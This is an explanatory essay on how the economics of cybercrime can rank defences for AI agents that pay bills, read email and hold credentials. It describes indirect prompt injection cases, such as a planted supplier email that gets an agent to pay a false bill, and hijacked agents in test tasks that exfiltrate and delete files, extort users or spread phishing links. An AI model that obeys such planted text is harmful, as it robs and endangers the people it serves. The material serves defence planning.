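# Using attacker economics to prioritize defenses for autonomous AI agents

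## AI agents as targets for profit-seeking attackers

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as browsing, running code, sending email or making payments, with little human supervision. People and companies have begun to give agents access to their inboxes, databases and payment cards, and that access is worth money to criminals. The economics of cybercrime studies what attacks cost, what they earn, and how costs and earnings lead criminals to switch targets. It can help predict which agent abilities criminals will attack first, and so where the people who build and run agents should spend on defence and testing.

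An agent might work for the owner of a small design firm, sorting her email, looking up suppliers on the web and paying routine bills with a card she has linked to it. It runs a loop that *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes for agents in general. The model plans a step, picks a tool, runs it, adds the result to its working text, and repeats until it has met the goal or used up its budget. An email or web page that a tool fetches therefore ends up in the same working text as the owner's request.

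### From an email to the attacker's money

An attacker sends the firm an email that looks like a supplier's reminder but includes text, meant for the agent, that presents a bill as approved and due. When the owner asks the agent to clear her inbox, it reads the email, treats the planted text as part of its job, and pays the bill. The attacker pays only to send one email, and doesn't have to guess a password or break into a computer.

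The firm has now lost money, but the attacker cannot yet safely spend it. The payment went to an accomplice, who takes a cut, because an account in the attacker's own name would lead the police to the attacker. The bank may still freeze the account or reverse the payment, and the chance of that depends heavily on how soon the owner notices. This stage, turning access or stolen data into money the attacker can keep, is called monetization. The cash-out share is the fraction of the value taken that the attacker keeps after reversals, fees and middlemen. If the attacker takes $1,000 from the firm and keeps $300, the cash-out share is 30%.

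The firm is invented, but people who secure agents for a living worry about very similar cases. OpenAI describes a hypothetical malicious email that leads a browsing agent to forward the user's tax documents to the attacker. In a test described in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) needed only a €0.02 bank transfer to make first contact with a bank's assistant. Their company, Blue41, sells protection for agents.

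In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted agent with high privileges that does for an outsider what the outsider could not do directly. Because the trusted agent carried out every action, the logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Late detection gives a thief more time to move the money before anyone tries to reverse the payment.

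### Injections and exploits

The planted text in the email is a prompt injection, an instruction that someone inserts into a model's input to make it depart from what its developer or user wants. In direct prompt injection, the attacker interacts with the model as a user, like a customer who tries to persuade a shop's refund agent to issue a refund the shop doesn't owe. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. Indirect injection can reach any agent that reads the attacker's text, whereas direct injection works only on agents that accept the attacker as a user, and a single web page can expose many agents to an indirect injection.

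Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, use "agent hijacking" to mean indirect injection that causes an agent to take harmful actions. They explain in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that these attacks exploit an old weakness in computing, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the task material into one input, and an attacker can disguise an instruction as task material.

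An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain access or take value, and a zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in its *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022), notes that sophisticated attackers may invest in finding zero-days, but that attackers also use known flaws on machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Attackers bear the expense of finding a zero-day before they reach their first victim. Unlike these older attacks, a prompt injection needs no flaw of this sort, since the agent's software may be doing exactly what its programmers intended.

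A single attack often combines the two. In one of CAISI's test tasks, the goal was to make a hijacked agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, after which the attacker could proceed with an ordinary intrusion. Attackers can also target the software around the model. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers in early 2026 had not broken the core security of the leading models, and turned to the libraries, connectors and add-on "skills" that link models to other systems. A criminal who wants the design firm's money has reason to prefer one of these routes only if it is cheaper or more reliable than the others.

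### Attacks on agents and attacks by AI

People use the phrase "AI cyberattack" for two different events. One is an attack on an AI agent, in which the criminal wants something that the victim's agent holds. The other is an attack carried out by AI, in which the criminal uses a model to do work they would otherwise have to do themselves or pay for. The victim of this second kind of attack need not own any AI. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, reports on a single operator who used agents to attack more than a hundred targets.

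Official and industry bodies make the same distinction. The Google Threat Intelligence Group sorts its findings under "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence as separate tasks in its December 2025 draft guidelines.

Attacks by AI matter to the owner of the design firm because they make her agent cheaper to attack. An attacker has to find firms that use agents like hers, write an email that suits each firm, try different wordings until one works, and keep up with changes in the model, all of which takes labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) centres its threat model on an attacker who wants money, has the technical skill, and is short mainly of human labour. Such an attacker would do best to spend human hours on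 a large company, but can use AI agents to attack several thousand design firms as well, because language models can run attempts in parallel, as the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) points out.

Google's security researchers make this argument about indirect injection in particular. They write that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits, and that injection used to be difficult and often reached AI systems that could not carry out harmful actions reliably. They expect more attacks and better ones, because more capable agents are worth more to an attacker and automation lowers the cost of attacking. This is a forecast from a company that sells both AI models and security services. The reasoning does not depend on who offers it, but it leaves out that defenders can use the same cheap automation.

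A hijacked agent can belong to both categories at once. In another of CAISI's test tasks, the hijacked agent sends a personalised email with a suspicious link to everyone its user is due to meet that day. The victim still owns the agent and pays for its computing, but the agent now works for the attacker, and its emails come from an address the recipients know.

### What an agent holds

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the assets at stake in an agent as sensitive data, credentials, the machines it runs on, and the integrity of its behaviour. For a thief, it is more useful to group these assets by how they can be turned into money.

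Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to prove to other systems that it may act. An attacker who copies a credential can use it from anywhere without the agent, or sell it, until someone cancels it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that credentials are easiest to steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. Thieves don't need to know how to exploit the credentials themselves; the Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one criminal group that stole cloud credentials and made its money through partnerships with extortion gangs.

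Attackers can get money most directly from agents that are authorized to make payments, and companies are now giving consumers' agents that authority. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on November 13, 2026, at first for adult US subscribers to its Pro plan, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The agent pays with a token that stands in for the card, and the user approves each purchase with Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). These protections make it hard for an attacker to steal card numbers from the agent or buy something without the user noticing.

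OpenAI expects users to later delegate purchases to agents within set spending limits, categories or periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). If nobody confirms each purchase any longer, the spending limit becomes roughly the most that a thief can take from one user before somebody checks. Six major banks have already warned of new fraud risks from shopping agents, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*.

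Private data takes more work to turn into money, because the attacker has to find a buyer for it, commit fraud with it, or extort its owner. An agent with access to files can do much of the extortion itself. In one of CAISI's test tasks, the hijacked agent sends the user's largest files to the attacker, deletes the originals, and emails the user a demand for money.

Criminals also want an agent's computing capacity, both on the machine where it runs and in the account that pays for its model. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that pool many accounts with AI companies behind one connection, and notes that criminals could use them to resell unauthorized access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count running up a victim's bills as an attack goal, under the name "Denial of Cash", but an attacker who only makes an agent waste computing time costs the victim money without earning any.

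The last asset is influence over what users buy. When the owner asks her agent to find a printer, an attacker who can steer the answer towards one shop can sell that influence to the shop. Google found web pages with hidden text that tries to get AI assistants to promote one business over others, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes similar attempts to gain visibility by manipulating AI search systems. With financial agents, more money can be at stake. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) gives the example of a news article with hidden text that instructs a trading agent to make a trade that profits the attacker. Influencing purchases also has an advantage for attackers because the user pays for a real product and may never suspect anything, so there is often no theft to report and no payment to reverse.

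### Who attacks, and why

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts attackers by their main motive. Cybercriminals want money, and states pursue geopolitical aims. Hacktivists and terrorist groups act on ideology, thrill-seekers look for satisfaction, and insiders are often unhappy with their employer.

An attacker who is after money does not care which firm it comes from. If the design firm becomes too much trouble, the attacker will target another, or turn to something else if no firm is worth the trouble. A defence can therefore work without fixing any technical weakness, provided it reduces the attacker's profit enough. For example, a bank that holds payments to new recipients for a day doesn't make the agent harder to fool, but the attacker may no longer gain enough from fooling it.

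The economic method describes profit-seeking attackers best and others only in part, because the others are not after income. A state that spies on a ministry wants that ministry's documents and will not accept another's. It can spend far more than the documents would sell for, and a lower cash-out share makes no difference to it because it does not plan to sell them. Saboteurs want to cause damage, and pranksters want to pass the time. Some of the hidden texts that Google found were meant only to change an assistant's tone, and others were meant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Neither kind would have earned its author any money. Money and effort still matter to these attackers, since a prankster, for example, will give up on a trick that takes a month.

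The groups partly overlap. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that state-sponsored attackers may also pursue money, and that some states have working relationships with organised criminals. A shop that plants text to win recommendations is seeking profit, though its owner may not see themselves as an attacker. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also describes site owners who plant instructions to keep automated data collectors off their content, and who would probably say they are defending themselves.

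### What should come first

Developers need to decide what to protect first partly because they cannot simply stop prompt injection. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said some of these attacks are likely to persist. The company launched its wallet eleven months later. OpenAI's security chief, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, expected adversaries to "spend significant time and resources" on ways to fool its agent. According to The Decoder, they can try this through emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and any website.

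Every defence also has a drawback. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase, and advises users to give an agent only the data that a task requires. But an owner who has to read and approve every email and bill gains little from having an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This would remove much of what a thief could want, but also much of the reason to buy an agent that can make payments.

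Defenders have to set priorities, and the obvious ways of doing so conflict. One is to start with the agents that can do the most. "The impact scales with AI privilege," says Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint sells protection, but the point is hard to dispute. However, the impact on the victim is not the same as the attacker's income. Wiping the design firm's files could ruin it and earn the attacker nothing. Steering its printer purchases costs the owner only a few dollars, but an attacker who does the same to a million owners has a profitable business.

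A profit-seeking attacker will continue an attack only while the money they expect to keep exceeds what the attack costs. Defenders therefore need to know which of an agent's abilities (reading strangers' text, holding keys, running code, making payments, recommending) meets that condition soonest and for the most attackers. They also need to know at which stage, from the first email to the transfer into an accomplice's account, they can most cheaply make the attack unprofitable. Ranking defenses this way will give too little weight to spies and saboteurs, so a defender who has reason to fear them needs to budget for them separately.

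## Theory: when an attack is worth making

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, compare an attack's income with its cost in a toy model, which they adapted from earlier work on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays):

value of an attack = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

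The last term is a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, whatever the number of victims. If it is $50,000 and each infected computer brings in $2, the attacker has to infect 25,000 computers to break even.

Fixed costs have pushed attackers towards popular software. A program with 10,000 users is usually cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, it isn't a thousand times cheaper. An attacker who chose the smaller program would give up 99.9% of the victims but save a much smaller share of the cost.

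Because attackers need many victims, their attacks have also stayed crude. Some people would pay more to keep a secret on their computer private than to get their files back, but an attacker would have to read each victim's messages to find it. Ransomware gangs lock everyone's files instead.

### Depth or breadth

Carlini and colleagues conclude that attackers have had to choose between spending months on one rich target, such as a bank, and sending the same simple attack to millions of people. A small design firm, for example, wasn't worth a skilled attacker's time, so it got clumsy scam emails instead.

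AI may remove this choice in two ways. A language model can search neglected programs for simple flaws, which could lower the fixed cost enough to make a program with a few thousand users worth attacking. It can also read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay for. Carlini and colleagues found that such attacks were still too expensive in May 2025 but expected this to change, because the price of a given level of model performance had fallen at least ninefold in three years.

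Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter less to criminals than to honest businesses. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* relies on the same reasoning. This reasoning holds only when a failed attempt does the attacker no further harm, which is not always the case. Carlini and colleagues themselves give the example of malware that sends itself to a victim's contacts, where a single suspicious contact can warn the victim and end the operation.

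### The calculation for an AI agent

For an attack on agents, "profit per exploit" needs splitting up, because the attacker can fail at several points between the first email and the money. A fuller version is

expected profit = N(pkV − d) − F

The last column of the table holds invented values, which describe no real attack.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented baseline |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of agents the attacker reaches | (to be worked out) |
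| p | Attack success rate: the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | 1% |
| V | Value within reach of each agent | $200 |
| k | Cash-out share | 0.3 |
| d | Marginal cost: what the attacker pays for each further agent | $0.05 |
| F | Fixed cost | $20,000 |

When an attack succeeds, the attacker takes $200 and keeps $60 of it. Only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so each agent reached is worth 60 cents on average, or 55 cents after the five cents it costs to reach. The attacker has to recover $20,000 at 55 cents a time. The break-even point, the number of targets at which expected income equals cost, is therefore

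N = F / (pkV − d) = $20,000 / $0.55 ≈ 36,400 agents

At that point the attacker has robbed about 364 people of $72,700 in total and has made no profit at all.

If pkV is smaller than d, the attacker loses money on every agent and can't make it up by reaching more of them. With the other variables at their baseline values, this happens when the success rate is below about one in 1,200. Above that rate, any attack will pay if it reaches enough agents. An agent product can therefore become a target by becoming more popular, even if it is no easier to fool.

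The fixed cost of $20,000 may be much too high. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the model fees for developing an automated injection system at about $20, plus about $115 worth of subscription usage, though a criminal would also need labour and a way to cash out. If the fixed cost were $2,000, the break-even point would be about 3,600 agents. The marginal cost can be zero when many agents read the same source, as with the false news item in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of trading agents.

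The success rate of attacks varies too much between tasks for one number to describe it. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested customer-service agents against customers who try to cheat them. Attacks on airline support succeeded about 56% of the time, and the rates in some fields were several times as high as in others.

### Why most people escape

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has written several papers on why most internet users come to no harm even though they neglect basic precautions. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that not every user can face their own determined attacker who keeps trying until something works, which is the situation security experts traditionally imagine. Even if there were two million attackers in the world, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

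An attacker who is after money also has to make a profit on average, counting the failures. Florêncio and Herley give an example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it would earn. AI could reduce this cost. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to collect personal details from social media to help guess passwords.

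*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. A non-scalable attack takes work for each target, so doubling the targets doubles the cost. The paper compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Assuming the campaign also cost $2,800, an attacker with the same budget who spent an hour on each target, at the minimum wage, could reach only 386 people. That attacker would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per target to do equally well.

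Personal attention makes people easier to fool. Herley cites an experiment in which personalised phishing emails (emails that appear to come from a trusted sender) succeeded 72% of the time and generic ones 16%. This 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to offset targeted attackers' 900,000-fold disadvantage. They therefore have to find victims who are much richer than average, which is possible only if wealth is concentrated in a few people and visible to outsiders.

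Making an attack 4.5 times as effective is worth far more to someone who attacks agents than to a spammer. A spammer with returns like those in Herley's example could afford to spend only about $0.00002 more per email for that improvement. In the invented baseline, each agent reached brings in 60 cents, so the same improvement would add $2.10 per agent. That is too little to pay a person to research a design firm, but enough for a language model to read a good deal about it. This supports Carlini and colleagues' claim that attackers can have both depth and breadth, at least where each agent controls a reasonable amount of money.

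Herley also gives a reason to doubt that the profits would last. When many criminals automate the same attack, they flood the market with what they steal, and its price falls. If AI makes tailored attacks cheap for everyone, the price of whatever criminals steal from agents could fall too.

Stolen bank passwords already sell for little because they are easier to steal than to use. Thieves need accomplices, called "money mules", to send the money on in a form that banks can't reverse. According to Herley, a thief can use each mule only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. If that holds for payments by agents, the 364 thefts in the baseline would require at least 182 mules.

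Mules become harder to find as the attack grows, so the cash-out share is unlikely to stay at 30%. Thieves who can take money in an irreversible form avoid this limit. Carlini and colleagues say Bitcoin changed the economics of malware by making illicit transfers easier.

### Choosing gullible victims

Some attacks are easy to start but take a lot of work to finish. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the scammer may have to correspond for weeks with each person who replies. If that person sees through the scam just before paying, the scammer's work on them is wasted.

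*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) proposes that this cost explains why the emails are so unconvincing. A more believable story would attract more replies, but mostly from people who would never pay. An absurd one puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the only people worth the scammer's time.

Suppose an attacker earns G from a successful attempt and loses C on a failed one. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if the share of people who would eventually pay is greater than C/(G + C). If 1% would pay, a success has to earn more than 99 times what a failure costs.

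When that condition fails, attackers have to pick their targets, which quickly gets harder as good targets become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can tell a good target from a bad one 90% of the time. If good targets fall from one person in ten to one in a hundred, the most profitable strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims. The other good targets escape because picking them out would cost the attacker too much.

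In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (Cognition and Culture), Radu Umbres disputes Herley's explanation. He points out that Herley has no data on how often different emails succeed, and that the senders may simply be inexperienced and short of resources. This is a good objection to the claim about scammers' reasons. But clumsy emails could have the filtering effect even if nobody intended it, and a scammer who stumbled on a profitable wording would have reason to keep it.

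Filtering matters less when following up on a target takes little work. An attacker doesn't need weeks to persuade an agent to pay a false bill, so they lose little by trying agents that turn out to have nothing worth stealing. Filtering still matters if a person has to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer for stolen files. By the same theory, if a language model can handle an ordinary scam's correspondence for a few cents, scammers have less reason to deter sceptical people, and their emails should become more believable.

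### Reusing old tools

Attackers can avoid a new fixed cost by reusing exploits they already have. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) observe that attackers on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws listed in public databases. They argue that this is because an attacker won't build a new exploit while the old one is still profitable.

In their model, an attacker has an exploit that works on fewer and fewer computers as owners install the fix. Keeping it in use costs almost nothing. A new exploit would reach more computers but has a high fixed cost, so the attacker does best to wait. Written with F for that fixed cost, the best waiting time is

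T = (1/δ) × ln[F/r − Mδ/(λ + δ)]

Here r is the revenue from each computer, M is the number of computers that only the new exploit can reach, λ is the rate at which owners install fixes, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive, and less if each computer brings in more revenue or the exploit reaches many new computers. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of the same program reaches no new computers, so Allodi and colleagues predict that mass attackers will use only one exploit per version.

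They tested the model on records from the security company Symantec, covering attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. Most of the predictions held, though the results for server software were mixed. The clearest exception to the one-exploit rule was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer, where the second exploit was largely a copy of the first and so took almost no work to build. Among pairs of attacks on the same computer 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, estimated that attackers replace an exploit after two years.

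The evidence fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. The main statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and the data are more than a decade old and come from one company's customers. Allodi and colleagues concede that attackers might reuse exploits because few people can write new ones, or because the parts of an attack are hard to buy. They think a shortage of skilled exploit writers is less likely, since many sellers compete in underground markets.

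If the theory is right, criminals whose existing methods work will be slow to start attacking agents. An injection may also stop working long before it has paid for itself, because a company that runs an agent on its own servers can update the agent for every customer at once. Owners of ordinary computers, by contrast, can take more than six months to install a fix on 90% of their machines.

However, a new injection may cost very little to develop. Allodi and colleagues note that if the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, attackers in their model no longer have a reason to wait, and defenders again face attackers who might use every flaw. Attackers of agents would still need a way to make money from the attack, but they can reuse the same one with a new injection.

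### The attacker's best alternative

An attack is worth making only if it earns more than the attacker could make by spending the same time and money on something else. Suppose the time and money needed for the baseline attack would bring in a profit of $10,000 from ordinary phishing. Adding this opportunity cost to the fixed cost raises the number of agents the attacker needs to reach from 36,400 to about 54,500. An attack that reached 45,000 agents would make a profit of $4,750, which is less than the attacker would have made from phishing.

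The comparison depends on which resource the attacker is short of. If money mules are scarce, each one is worth using only for the largest available theft. A $200 payment from an agent may use up the same mule as a $5,000 transfer from a hacked bank account, so a thief with access to both will choose the bank account, no matter how many agents they could attack.

Criminals' opportunity costs differ, which affects who will attack agents first. An established ransomware gang gives up a lot of income when it tries something new, while a beginner with no partners or reputation gives up very little and may attempt attacks that a gang would ignore. Early attacks on agents could therefore be amateurish even if they are profitable.

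An agent's appeal to attackers also depends on what other targets are available. If banks got better at stopping fraudulent transfers from hacked accounts, some thieves would move to other targets, which could include agents. Criminologists call this displacement. A lack of attacks therefore doesn't show that agents are secure, since criminals may just find other targets more profitable.

### Problems with the theory

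The formula uses averages, but the amounts that agents control are probably very uneven. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 agents give access to $20 and the other gives access to $180,000. The average is still about $200, so the break-even point doesn't change. But an attacker who reaches 36,400 agents has about a 70% chance of never successfully attacking a $180,000 agent. In that case the attack brings in about $2,200 and costs about $21,800. A well-funded gang can repeat the attack until it succeeds against one of these agents, while a lone criminal will probably run out of money first.

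Similarly, Herley argues that attackers with little money should avoid some attacks that would pay on average, because they may run out before one succeeds. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim.

Criminals may also get the calculation wrong. They have to try attacks to learn how many good targets exist and what each is worth, and competitors have no reason to share results. Herley imagines an attacker who thinks good targets are ten times as common as they are, expects five times the true gain relative to cost, and overrates their own ability to spot victims. This attacker would earn almost 7,000 times less than expected. People who make such mistakes will eventually give up, but they can harm many victims first. The theory is therefore a better guide to which attacks will last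 than to which ones people will try.

Allodi and colleagues let revenue include admiration on hacker forums, so their model covers some attackers who don't want money. But an attacker who only wants access doesn't have to turn it into money, the step that stops many thieves. Herley mentions the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly, and Herley doubts that the attackers could have made any.

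The most serious problem is that the important numbers are unknown. Allodi and colleagues could observe attacks on a million computers but not what any attacker earned, so they used the severity of each flaw as a rough substitute for revenue. The baseline shows how much the unknown numbers matter. With a success rate of 5% and a cash-out share of 0.5, the attacker breaks even at about 4,000 agents. With a success rate of 0.2% and a cash-out share of 0.1, each agent costs more to reach than it brings in, so the attack is never profitable.

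Comparing two abilities of the same agent requires less information. If the design firm's agent can both pay bills and send files, an attacker can target either ability with the same email, so the cost of reaching the agent is the same. The fixed cost and success rate may also be similar. The main difference is kV, the amount the attacker would keep from a false payment or the stolen files.

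## Measurements of spam, malware and exploit markets

Whether an attack is profitable depends on figures that criminals have no reason to publish. Researchers have obtained some of them by taking over part of a spam network, buying from spammers, and reading leaked deals between exploit sellers and their customers. Much of this evidence is more than ten years old, but it covers every stage from the first message to the payment.

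### One order per 12 million emails

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge. In the late 2000s a botnet called Storm sent so much spam that an IBM security specialist said it was earning "millions and millions of dollars every day".

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what some of this spam earned. Storm used some infected computers to relay orders from the criminals' servers to the computers that sent the emails. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the links in some of the emails. People who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where the researchers could count visitors and attempted purchases without taking anyone's money.

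Over 26 days, Kanich and colleagues followed almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, for a total of $2,732, or about one order per 12 million emails. Herley's comparison of spam with targeted attacks uses this campaign. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the Storm botnet, so its pharmacy spam as a whole may have brought in $7,000 a day. That could be a healthy business, but it is far less than millions a day.

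Storm also sent about 122 million emails with links to fake greeting cards, which would have infected the computers of people who opened them. The team replaced the malware with a harmless program, and 541 people ran it, or one per 226,000 emails. That is about 55 times the rate at which the emails advertising pills led to orders. The success rate depends heavily on the task, as it does for attacks on agents, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

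Services that sent spam for hire charged about $80 per million emails. At that price, the pharmacy emails would have cost ten times what they earned. Storm kept sending them anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that its owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid only to build and maintain the botnet. If so, their profits may have been thin enough for a modest new defence to wipe out.

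### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), traced spam through to the delivery of the goods it advertised. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, worked out which shops belonged to the same sellers, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

Most spammers worked on commission. An "affiliate program" ran the shop, took the payment and arranged delivery, and the spammer typically received 30–50% of each sale. This commission is the spammer's cash-out share, before subtracting the cost of sending the spam.

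Levchenko and colleagues then asked which part of this business would be hardest to replace if someone shut it down.

| Resource | Share of spam that relied on the largest provider | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web servers | Just over 10% | As little as $30 a month, with thousands of providers to choose from |
| Banks that accepted card payments | Over 60% (over 95% for the top three) | Days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

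Levchenko and colleagues kept placing test orders for four months after the main study. Many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared. Three medicine sellers moved to it, and the other sellers that switched went to banks the team had already identified. The team proposed that Western banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. A handful of test purchases would reveal any new bank faster than sellers could open accounts there.

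They didn't test this proposal, but something similar happened to fake antivirus software, which warned people about infections they didn't have and charged $60–80 to remove them. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) reports that 2.2% of the people who saw the warnings paid, and that the sellers took in more than $130 million between 2008 and 2010. The business ended abruptly in 2011, when police, banks and researchers froze the payments. They also dismantled a botnet that distributed the software, so the frozen payments may not be the only cause.

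Ransomware became the leading scheme of this kind in 2012 and 2013. Its best-known early version took payment in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, so banks had no card payments to block. Blocking card payments had ended one crime, but it may also have pushed criminals towards these other payment methods.

### Buying an attack in parts

Early spammers had to write the emails, build the shop, store the goods and take the payments themselves. Thomas and colleagues describe how, by 2015, a criminal could buy nearly all of this from specialists. For example, a spammer selling fake handbags on Twitter could buy fake accounts from a merchant, who paid others for internet addresses, phone numbers and solutions to CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs).

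Thomas and colleagues divide this economy into "profit centers", which take money from victims, and "support centers", which sell services to other criminals. Support centers depend on profit centers for all their income, so they shrink if the crimes they serve stop making money.

Specialists sold access to infected computers for $100–180 per thousand machines in the US or UK, and for less than $10 per thousand in much of the world. A buyer with a plan for making money from these computers therefore didn't need to know how to break into them.

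Black-market prices also let defenders measure how well a defence works. When Google began asking new users to verify a phone number, the price of 1,000 fake Google accounts rose from about $30 to as much as $500. Criminals then found better supplies of cheap foreign SIM cards, which weakened the defence without making it useless. A company that sells agents could similarly track the price of hijacking them, if a large enough market develops.

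Asking prices can mislead. Some sellers charged $1 for 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs while others charged $20, and many sellers were frauds. Thomas and colleagues also say that nobody knows how many criminals buy these services and how many still do the work themselves.

### Inflated losses

Estimates of cybercrime revenue are even less reliable. Thomas and colleagues collected 11, seven of which came from law enforcement with no explanation of how they were calculated.

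Some early studies valued the criminal economy by adding up the stolen goods advertised in chatrooms. Herley and Florêncio objected in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that this confuses claimed losses with real ones. Someone who offers a card with a $5,000 balance for $10 probably can't get at the $5,000 or doesn't have the card. Buyers can't tell good cards from bad ones, so they won't pay much for any, and few people in such a market are likely to earn much.

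In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley also criticized surveys that ask the public about losses. A small number of victims suffer most of the losses, so the estimated total depends on a few unverified answers. In a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who wrongly reports losing $10,000 adds $2 billion to the national estimate. Other people's mistakes are unlikely to cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

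A defender who budgets by such totals could easily protect the wrong thing. Even a correct total would measure victims' losses rather than attackers' income.

### What an exploit sells for

People who find a software flaw can sell it in three kinds of market. In a bug bounty program, the software's maker pays for a private report so it can fix the flaw. Brokers pay for exploits and resell them to governments and surveillance companies without telling the maker. Criminals also advertise exploits to one another.

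Brokers offer the most. The broker Crowdfense published a price list in 2024 that SC Media summarizes:

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Android phone | Up to $5 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | $3–5 million |
| Safari browser | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | Up to $3 million |

The top offers for phone exploits were the same in 2026, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Google paid about $17 million in bug bounties in all of 2025, enough to buy two iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's top price. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) puts Apple's highest standard bounty at $2 million. Ellis founded a company that runs bug bounty programs.

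These are advertised maximums, and sellers may get much less. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defense contractor, stole at least eight exploit components, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. SecurityWeek reported that he sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had advertised payments of up to $20 million. A judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, or about $162,500 per component.

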